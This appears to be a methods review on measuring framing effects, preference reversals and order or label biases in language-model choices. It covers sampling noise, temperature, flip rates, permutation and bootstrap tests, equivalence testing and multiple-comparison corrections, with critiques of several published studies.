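# How Framing, Time Horizon and Payoff Display Change the Choices of Large Language Models

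## Preferences, framing and how a language model makes a choice

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, and people now delegate decisions about money, hiring and medical care to such programs. Researchers who study how these models choose have borrowed many of their experiments from the psychology of human decisions, especially from work on framing, which examines how choices change when the same options are worded differently.

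The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes. The descriptions gave the programmes' outcomes as lives saved for one group of 152 students and as deaths for a second group of 155.

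| Programme | What the students read | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that no one is | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, because if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same, because saving all 600 means nobody dies. Yet most students who read about lives saved chose the sure option, while most who read about deaths chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

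Each student read only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the fall from 72% to 22% means that at least half of the students would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

### What consistency requires

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Programme B has an expected value of 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 survivors, the same number Programme A saves for certain, so expected value gives no reason to favour either.

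Before averaging, expected utility replaces each outcome with a number for how much the decision-maker values it. Suppose someone values survivors by the square root of their number. The sure 200 is then worth about 14.1 and the gamble 1/3 × 24.5, or about 8.2, so this person takes A. Someone who places disproportionate value on saving everybody might take B. Either choice is consistent with the theory, but choosing A in one version and D in the other is not, because C has the same survivors as A, and D the same as B, so the sums are the same in both versions. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treat expected value as the simplest case of the theory, in which an amount of money is worth just its amount.

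A pair of money questions from Kahneman and Tversky (1979) produces the same contradiction. In the first, you receive 1,000 and then choose between a certain 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. In the second, you receive 2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both questions offer a choice between ending with 1,500 for certain and having equal chances of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most people took the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second, according to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which put these questions to language models.

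A frame is one of several descriptions of a decision that leave its options, outcomes and probabilities unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's conception of the problem, which the wording only partly controls. With a language model, the wording is what an experimenter can vary, so the term now refers to the description. Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind expected utility by how readily theorists had given them up. Some theorists had dropped transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z, but none had dropped invariance, which most theories assumed without stating it.

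The same paper offers a test of equivalence. Two descriptions belong to one problem if the decision-maker, on reflection, would agree that they do. The test can be awkward to apply. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote an outbreak scenario in gain and loss wordings and noted a possible flaw in the pair. The gain version mentions only the 200 people saved, while the loss version states that 400 will die. A reader who takes "200 are saved" to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it, so a change of choice between the two versions may be partly due to a difference in content.

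Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking about the same two options, such as having someone choose between them or put a price on each, reveal the same ranking. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concludes from decades of experiments that people violate both procedure invariance and description invariance.

### Three findings under one name

Researchers use the term "preference reversal" for three different findings.

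In one pattern, seen in the disease problem, the majority preference switches from one option to the other when the wording changes. This violates description invariance.

People sometimes choose one option over another but put a lower price on the one they chose. Slovic's review traces this to experiments in which people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest win but asked a higher selling price for a long shot with a bigger prize. The descriptions of the options stay the same and only the form of the question changes, so this normally counts as a violation of procedure invariance. The same mismatch occurs without any element of chance, when people choose the earlier of two delayed payments but put a higher cash price on the later one.

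The remaining finding concerns time. Suppose someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Both rewards have been delayed by 30 days and are still one day apart, yet the choice has reversed. This violates neither invariance requirement, since a payment today and a payment in a month are different outcomes. But it conflicts with a steady discount function, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of waiting. It also creates a practical problem, because if the person still has the same attitude to waiting on day 30, they will want to reverse their earlier decision and take the $100.

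In all three cases the favoured option has to change. If the share choosing the sure option falls from 95% to 70%, the change is a shift, because the sure option is still the favourite. A fall from 60% to 40% is a reversal, although it covers fewer percentage points. A medical example from Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper shows how large a shift can be. Respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer after reading the same statistics, given to some as survival rates and to others as mortality rates. Support for radiation was 18% among those who read survival rates and 44% among those who read mortality rates, so surgery kept its majority in both groups.

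Language models show both shifts and reversals. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each written in both gain and loss wording. They gave each version to each model in 30 new conversations. Across the four scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a shift, choosing the safe option in 97% of runs under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. GPT-4.1 showed a reversal, going from 100% to 38%. GPT-4o went from 100% to 59%, which is not a reversal because it still chose the safe option in most runs.

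### From token probabilities to an answer

These percentages come from asking one model the same thing repeatedly and getting different answers. The reason lies in how a model produces text.

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token in existing text, and it answers a question by making such predictions one after another. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model first uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Only the draw is random. The same text and settings give the same probabilities each time, but a token with a probability of 70% will still not be drawn in about three runs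 out of ten.

A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's leanings. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the formula. The model first assigns each token a score, and temperature T divides the scores before they become probabilities. If the prompt demands a reply of "A" or "B", if the two tokens have scores a and b, and if other tokens have negligible probability, then

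P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)).

If a exceeds b by 1, the model answers "A" 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring answer approaches 100%, and at very high temperatures the two answers become almost equally likely. In practice the effect can be small. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) asked a model to name the single best album, and the share of the model's most common answer fell from 90% at a temperature of 0.8 to 82% at 2.0.

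Under this formula, changing the temperature moves a share closer to or further from 50% but never across it, so for one-token answers temperature alone never produces a reversal. It can, however, change the apparent size of a frame effect, the difference in shares between two frames. Suppose the two earlier examples, 95% to 70% and 60% to 40%, were measured at a temperature of 1. Near zero, the first would become 100% in both frames, so the effect would disappear, and the second would become 100% in one frame and 0% in the other. An experiment at temperature zero therefore hides shifts that stay on one side of 50% and inflates reversals, and a model that gives the same answer every time may have been nearly indifferent. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, also warns that a repeated top answer does not establish that the probability is concentrated on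 it.

This holds when the answer is the first token. A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens, each drawn at random, and its final letter depends on that text. One early draw can change the rest of the argument. For that reason Wasson and colleagues, who read choice probabilities directly from the model, switched reasoning off in all five models they tested. They also had to leave out Claude, because Anthropic does not give outsiders its token probabilities. When the probabilities are unavailable, researchers run the prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

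The choice share is the fraction of repeated runs of one prompt in which the model picks a given option. It is measured one prompt at a time because pooling different prompts can hide the effect of option order. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play a two-player game and listed each of the two possible actions first in half of the prompts. In the version where the payoffs favoured neither action, Google's Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies. Each action's share was therefore 100% or zero on any single prompt, but 50% when pooled over the prompts, the same as if the model had chosen at random.

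### What "preference" means for a model

A language model's preference is a regularity in its choices. Saying that GPT-4.1 prefers the safe programme under gain wording means that it picks that programme in most runs. This does not imply that the model wants anything or has any inner experience. Even this narrow definition can be questioned. Wasson and colleagues call it an assumption to treat a first-token probability as a preference, and they add that a process could produce choices that form a perfectly orderly ranking without weighing anything.

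Buchanan and Foster are more willing to use the word "preference". They prove that the formula for token probabilities is identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which every option has a value and random noise affects each decision. The language model's scores depend on the whole prompt, so rewording it can change them, and the proof does not guarantee that they stay the same across frames. Only experiments can show whether they do. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, moving an option within the list could change the value the model attached to it.

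The form of a question also affects people's preferences. Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, which would explain this effect.

### One person once, one model a thousand times

People who have read the disease problem in terms of lives saved will remember it when they read the version about deaths, which is a good reason to give the two versions to different people. A model has no memory of earlier questions unless the software supplies it. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), every request to a model was independent, and the researchers created a memory condition by writing the earlier trials into the prompt. An experimenter can therefore give both frames to the same model a thousand times each without earlier questions affecting later answers.

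*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers in a conversation influence its later ones, so it is essential to start a new conversation for each question. Bini and colleagues accepted some risk of this influence because they wanted each simulated participant to answer both versions. They put the two scenarios into a single request, told the model to treat them as completely separate, and collected 100 responses to each question.

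A percentage also means something different when one model answers the same question repeatedly. If 72% of students choose Programme A, each student may have been certain of their choice. A choice share of 72% for a model means that the same model picks A in 72 runs out of 100.

Repeated runs of one model should not be counted as separate participants. Bini and colleagues do treat each request as an individual participant, because identical questions can produce different answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methods paper for psychologists, rejects that reading because all the answers come from the same network with the same training history, so counting them as separate people makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. The objection is sound when a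 claim concerns models in general, since more runs give a more precise estimate of one model's choice share on one prompt but no information about other models or scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand, whose study includes 11,519 choices, say their error margins mainly reflect variation between repeated runs of the same prompts.

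## Telling a systematic shift from sampling noise

Suppose a model picks the safe option in 70 of 100 runs under gain wording and in 50 of 100 under loss wording. The difference might be luck, since every answer involves random draws. It might also be real but limited to one pair of sentences, one scenario or one model. A shift is systematic if it repeats in the same direction more often than chance would explain, so a claim that a shift is systematic should specify whether it repeats across runs, wordings, scenarios or models.

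| The shift repeats across | Design that tests it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Run each of the two prompts many times in new conversations | This model treats these two texts differently |
| Neutral rewordings | Write several paraphrases or layouts of each frame and run them all | The shift does not depend on one choice of sentences |
| Scenarios | Write many different decisions, each in both frames | The shift extends to other decisions of this kind |
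| Models | Give the same materials to many models | The shift is common among models |

Neutral rewordings must not change the frame or the facts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends writing six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before data collection. Testing only one wording is risky because the size of the frame effect can depend on the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their original scenarios, and the frame effect varied across the three versions by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that, for one small Llama model, rewording a prompt typically produced about 58 times as much variation in scores as rerunning it.

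Each scenario topic has to appear in both frames. Chandramouli and Gernand's original set described an outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses, so a difference between frames could have come from the topics. They therefore added mirrored scenarios that gave the same facts in the opposite frame. These also showed how much one scenario can contribute to an average. When GPT-4.1 could read two cards of extra information before choosing, it still had an 11-point frame effect, but the effect was at most 1 point without the outbreak scenario.

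Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models are related. Three of the six models in that study come from OpenAI, and Kishore warns that models trained on overlapping data can share flaws.

### Why 30 runs of four scenarios are not 120 observations

Thirty runs of each of four scenarios give 120 answers per frame. Treating them as 120 independent observations assumes that the frame effect is the same in every scenario. If it is not, the uncertainty in the average effect has two parts:

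variance of the average = τ²/S + σ²/(S × R)

Here S is the number of scenarios, R the number of runs per frame in each scenario, τ² the variance of the true effect between scenarios, and σ² the sampling variance when comparing one run from each frame. Increasing R reduces only the contribution from sampling noise. With four scenarios, the variation between scenarios still contributes τ²/4, however large R is.

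Suppose the frame effects in four scenarios are 50, 30, 10 and −10 points, with overall choice shares of 60% and 40% in the two frames. The average effect is 20 points. Treating the 120 answers per frame as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 32 points, while using the four scenario effects gives about −21 to 61. The first interval is correct for the average over those four scenarios. Only the second applies to other scenarios, and it includes both positive and negative average effects.

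Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in ordinary tests of language models. When a reading test asks several questions about each passage, those about the same passage are not independent. Allowing for this made the standard error of one test's score about three times as large. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Miller also calculated the benefit of having a model answer each question more than once. If the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

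Kishore illustrates the trade-off with simulated ratings. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model had an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. When Kishore also counted variation across prompts and models as error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Running the same prompt five times raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

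Which level matters most depends on the task, so a small pilot that varies all of them is worth running. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that when models rated the safety of answers, the choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for under 0.5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions were the largest source of variance. In Messing's studies of safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and model were 53% to 70% too small.

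Chandramouli and Gernand's 120 runs per frame are useful even though they measure the average effect only in the four scenarios the researchers wrote. The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions.

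### Seventy runs against fifty

The opening example has one prompt in each frame, so it can only show a shift across runs. The frame effect is 70% − 50% = 20 percentage points. For two shares p and q, each from n independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 20, from about 7 to 33 points. Chandramouli and Gernand use Newcombe's method, which copes better with shares near 0% or 100%, and here it gives almost the same answer, 6 to 33. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect could be modest or very large.

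### Flip rates and their noise floor

Some studies report a flip rate instead, which is the share of matched pairs of answers, one from each frame, that disagree. Suppose a researcher pairs the 100 gain answers with the 100 loss answers at random. The expected results are:

| Gain answer | Loss answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Risky | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% |
| Risky | Safe | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% |
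| Same answer in both | | 50% |

The flip rate is 50%, but two runs of the gain prompt alone would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Most of the flips would therefore occur without any change of wording.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact relationship in *Instability Floors*, a study of whether patients' demographic details change the decisions of medical AI systems. They call the disagreement between identical runs the instability floor. For a choice between two options, the expected flip rate is the average of the floors in the two conditions plus the square of the effect. In the example, the floors of 42% and 50% average 46%, and the square of the 0.20 effect adds 4 points, so the expected flip rate is 50%.

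Because the frame effect is squared, small effects barely raise the flip rate. An effect of 10 points adds only 1 point. The flip rate can also fall below a floor measured in only one frame. If the choice shares are 60% and 80%, the frame effect is 20 points, but the flip rate is 44% and the floor in the first frame is 48%. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that wording has no effect.

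The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the example, 35% of pairs go from safe under gain wording to risky under loss wording, and 15% go the other way. The 20-point difference equals the frame effect. The two are equal for any shares p and q, because p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses this direction. If wording makes no difference, a pair that disagrees is as likely to go one way as the other. A split of 35 to 15 or more uneven would then occur about 0.7% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies a similar test to models that judge whether texts are biased, comparing how often errors in a text create a finding of bias with how often they remove one. A directional test can miss effects that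 run in opposite directions in different scenarios, because they can cancel out.

Noise floors vary too much for one study to rely on another's figure. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 invented medical cases ten times without changing anything. Their main model contradicted itself in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, but the rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) follows their approach and reports its noise floor next to the smallest effect its design could have detected.

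### Percentage points and log-odds

The same percentage-point shift can mean different things at different starting points. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a share p, put shares on a scale without a ceiling. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of about 2.9. Adding one unit moves 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98%.

This scale suits one-token answers because, under the formula for token probabilities, the log-odds of "A" over "B" equal the difference between the two tokens' scores divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a new wording that changes this difference by one changes the log-odds by one, whatever the starting probabilities. The shift in the opening example, from 70% to 50%, is 0.85 units.

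Percentage points and log-odds can lead to different conclusions. Across all versions of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash's frame effect fell from 30 percentage points to 8 when it could read four cards before choosing. On the log-odds scale, Chandramouli and Gernand estimated an effect of about −2.1 both with and without cards. The wording changed fewer choices when the model had cards, but much of that drop came from the safe option's share rising close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. Percentage points are better for measuring how many decisions change, while log-odds are better for comparing how strongly the wording influences a model in different conditions, including in tests of random utility models, which assume one fixed value for each option plus noise.

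Log-odds are infinite when a share reaches 0% or 100%. Chandramouli and Gernand used a statistical correction that keeps the estimates finite, but estimates at these extremes are still unstable. They attribute part of the size of GPT-4o-mini's effect with four cards (−7.1) to the model choosing the safe option in every run under gain wording.

### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise in principle, but it hides how close the options were, since choice shares of 51% and 99% both become 100%.

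The lost information also makes averages across questions noisier. In Miller's example, a model's probability of giving one answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a set of questions. Rounding each probability to 0% or 100%, as temperature zero does, triples the variance between questions, and further runs cannot reduce it. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone and either reading the token probabilities directly or averaging repeated answers. Messing adds that always taking the top token can commit a model that reasons at length to an early choice that does not represent its usual range of answers.

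Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated their test at temperature zero on four models running on their own computer. Three of them then gave no contradictory answers, but the fourth still did in 2.7% of pairs, as did a model on a commercial server in 2.3%. One known cause is tiny rounding differences in a server's calculations, which depend on the other requests it is processing at the time. Even perfect repeatability would remove only the variation between runs, leaving the variation between prompts and between models.

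### Shuffling labels and resampling scenarios

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The opening example has 200 answers, 120 safe and 80 risky. The test shuffles the "gain" and "loss" labels among them, recalculates the difference between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. Only about six shuffles in 1,000 give a difference of 20 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.006.

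A permutation test has to shuffle the condition labels in the same units in which the experimenter assigned them. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round game with the payoffs multiplied by ten different factors. Each factor applied to a whole game, so they shuffled the factors between games rather than between single decisions. They measured the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates across the ten factors. This gap would be above zero even if the payoffs had no effect, because ten noisy averages are almost never all equal. A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of an effect, but a permutation test can provide evidence by comparing the gap with the gaps that noise alone produces. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest gap, 8.1 points, with a p-value of 0.0025.

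The same reasoning applies to a study with four scenarios. A researcher can test for an effect across scenarios by swapping the two frame labels within each scenario, but four scenarios allow only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Even if all four effects point the same way, the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, however many runs each scenario has. The test needs at least six scenarios to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

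A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an effect by resampling the data. In a cluster bootstrap, the researcher draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and keeps each scenario's runs together. Some scenarios appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the effect for each of several thousand such samples, and the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% interval. Chandramouli and Gernand resampled single runs within each frame, so their intervals measure uncertainty at the level of runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled their 16 medical cases.

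This method also needs a reasonable number of clusters. Drawing four scenarios from four with replacement allows only 35 different selections. Bellibatlu and colleagues began with four medical cases and got a floor of 13.6%, and two of the six decisions apparently never changed. With 16 cases the floor was 8.7%, and they say the first result misled them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns that standard interval formulas can fail on small or clustered sets of questions.

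### Showing that an effect is small

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that wording has no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. To support a claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest effect that would not matter in practice. The test supports the claim if the whole confidence interval lies between that value and its negative.

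Chandramouli and Gernand set their threshold at 10 points. They called a model "swayed" if its frame effect was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval lay between −10 and 10, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The opening example would count as swayed, although its interval includes effects as small as 7 points. With four cards, GPT-4.1 had an effect of 4 points and was narrowly within threshold because its interval ended at 9.4. GPT-4o's effect of 6 points was inconclusive because its interval extended past 10.

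The result depends a good deal on the threshold. Of the 24 combinations of model and number of cards, two fell within 10 points, but none would have fallen within 5 and six would have within 15. Showing equivalence also takes more data than many studies collect. If both choice shares are near 50%, an interval for their difference based on 100 runs per frame extends about 14 points either side, so even two identical shares would not meet a 10-point threshold. Meeting it would take about 200 runs per frame, and that would still cover only one pair of prompts.

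### Many comparisons and plans made in advance

Testing 24 combinations at the 5% level gives about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no effect exists. Chandramouli and Gernand do not correct for this and call their intervals descriptive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, but it is so strict that it can miss real effects when there are hundreds of tests.

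The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the reported findings, on average. With 330 tests, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/330. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as findings.

No correction can account for comparisons that a researcher ran but did not report. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that language models make this problem worse, because testing another prompt, setting or way of reading the answers takes very little effort. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that choosing models and prompts to get a desired result could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant results.

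Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers publish their hypothesis, prompts and planned analysis before they collect data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* also includes the unit of analysis, the correction for multiple tests and a rule for when to stop collecting data. Without a stopping rule, a researcher can keep adding runs until chance produces a significant result.

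Published practice is often looser than this. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote their plan after seeing 360 runs but before the other 11,160, so they set the threshold before seeing most of the data, but the early runs could have influenced it. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded some of their decisions in a dated code repository before the relevant runs. They did not use a public registry, but the repository at least lets others check the order of events.

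### Two published procedures

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares flip rates, the share of paired cases in which a model's decision changes, with a measured baseline. Its system, ICE-Guard, gives a model pairs of cases that differ in one supposedly irrelevant detail. In the framing pairs, for example, "95% of patients survived" becomes "5% of patients died". For the baseline, Basu and Chakraborty wrote 300 control pairs, 30 in each of ten fields such as lending and health care, that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym. About 5% of these pairs produced different decisions. They then used an exact binomial test to check whether a flip rate was above 5%, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 330 combinations of model, field and type of change.

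Averaged over eleven models and ten fields, changes of framing flipped 5.0% of decisions, the same as Basu and Chakraborty's baseline estimate of noise. They nevertheless present this average as evidence of framing bias. The evidence is stronger in finance, where the flip rate was 20.4%, with an interval from 14% to 29%.

The control pairs are a good choice because they capture the effect of small prompt changes as well as sampling noise. Using one baseline for all ten fields is harder to defend, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found an eightfold difference between types of decision. Investment advice may involve more finely balanced decisions than the other fields, so part of the 20.4% could be a higher noise floor. Each model was also tested on only ten framing pairs per field, and at least three had to flip for a single test to reach the 5% level, even without correction. ICE-Guard counts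 flips but not their direction, so it cannot show whether positive wording consistently favours one answer.

ICE-Guard also includes a check that replaces the targeted change with 20 random word substitutions. Basu and Chakraborty treat a "win rate" above 55% as a sign of a systematic effect. But their formula counts a case as a win only if the targeted change flipped the decision, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate. No field had a flip rate above 23%, so none could have reached the 55% threshold.

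Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, separate sampling noise from the effect of rewording by testing for noise first. They wrote 100 questions that ask a model to recommend one of two options, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. The model gives a reference answer at temperature zero, then answers the unchanged question ten more times at temperature 1. Any different answer counts as a failure. The next tier uses about four equivalent versions of each question, which swap the order of the options, ask which option is worse instead of better, do both, or replace a term with a near-synonym. One reversed recommendation is again a failure. Later tiers narrow or widen the situation, which can be a good reason to change a recommendation, so they do not test description invariance.

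The number of questions that failed one of the first two tiers ranged from 25 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B. Vardi and Sedoc do not regard every failure as a defect, since a model may vary its answer because the options are close. Human disagreement gives this reading some support. People tended to disagree more on the questions that failed, and for six of the seven models, adding the answers to the equivalent versions improved predictions of that disagreement over those based on the ten repetitions alone.

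The pass mark of ten matching answers fails many fairly firm preferences, because a model that picks one option 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row. Passing is also weaker evidence of a firm preference than it appears, since ten matching answers are compatible with a choice share as low as 74%. The equivalent versions run only once each, at temperature zero, where a trivial change can flip a near tie. A reversal between them shows that the recommendation depends on the wording, but measuring the size of the shift would require repeated runs of both versions.

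## Answer order, labels and neutral rewording

Rewriting a gain as a loss also changes the prompt's length and exact words, and perhaps which option comes first. Any of these can change a model's answers, so a researcher needs to know how much the choice share varies between prompts with the same frame. Suppose a model picks the safe option in 70% of runs under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, but five neutral rewordings of the gain prompt give shares ranging from 45% to 80%. The 20-point frame effect is then smaller than the 35-point range across rewordings, and a different pair of prompts might have reversed it.

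### Order bias that looks like a preference

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its label, such as "A" (label bias). Most prompts can't separate the two, since the first option is also labelled "A". According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, researchers agree that the bias can be large but dispute its direction.

Whether a model favors the first or second option seems to depend on both the model and the question. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models chose between pairs of first names, numbers or invented cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini picked the first of two cities 39% of the time. Other tests found much less bias. *PerSo* (2026) asked models to compare two persuaders,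 and 12 of 15 models chose the first one between 45% and 58% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that one model changed its answer in 1.4% of exact repeats and in just under 9% of pairs when the options swapped places.

The table shows how four imaginary models would choose between a safe and a risky option.

| Model | Picks safe option when it comes first | Picks safe option when it comes second | Average |
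|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe option, no order bias | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No preference, leans towards the first option | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| No preference, no order bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "B", the second option | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A study that always lists the safe option first would get 80% from each of the first two models and could mistake the order bias for a preference. The error is worse if the order changes with the frame. If the safe option comes first in the gain prompt and second in the loss prompt, the second model would show a 60-point frame effect even though it responds only to the order.

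*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that telling GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 that the order is random does not help. The usual solution is to list each option first in half of the runs and average the results. Averaging separates the first two models in the table, but the other three all average 50%. Pooling the results in Foster's study similarly hid Gemma 4's fixed habit of picking the first action.

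Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found the same problem in a test of models' values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, 20 times in each answer order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs. They called a dilemma locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. For Opus, 61% of dilemmas were locked in Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the direct API and 22% with reasoning switched on. About 34% would appear locked by chance if a model were indifferent, so only the 61% figure is good evidence of locking.

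Order bias can also hide a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but its choice depended on the order of the texts for 72% of the items. On the other 28%, it chose its own text 83% of the time.

### Crossed designs and the yes-no bias

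If a model approves of an action, it should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models often give the same answer to both questions. The model might favour the word "no", favour the option that comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. With only two questions, a researcher cannot tell these explanations apart.

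In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas from ten models, some of them at several levels of reasoning. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The basic design combines each verb ("approve" or "oppose") with each answer order ("yes or no" or "no or yes") to separate their effects.

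Let p₊ be the share of answers that support this action when the model has to answer "yes" to support it, and p₋ the share when it has to answer "no". Then

bias = p₊ − p₋ and stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1.

A model that supports the action 80% of the time in both cases has a bias of 0 and a stance of 0.6. A model that always answers "no" has a bias of −1 and a stance of 0. Subtraction removes the model's opinion from the bias score, and addition removes its tendency to favor "yes" or "no" from the stance score.

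Huang uses the same arithmetic to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, calculating the bias once with "yes" first and once with "no" first. The average of the two is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" first, which Huang splits into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the order. This implies a bias of −0.49 with "no" first. The model was biased towards the word "no" and towards the answer that came last. The exact sizes are uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete enough to use.

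Huang tested for a tendency to accept or reject whatever the question proposes by replacing "yes" and "no" with letters, with "A" meaning yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the yes-no test (−0.08), but a bias of +0.42 towards affirmative answers in the letter test. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing only the verb, this bias fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero.

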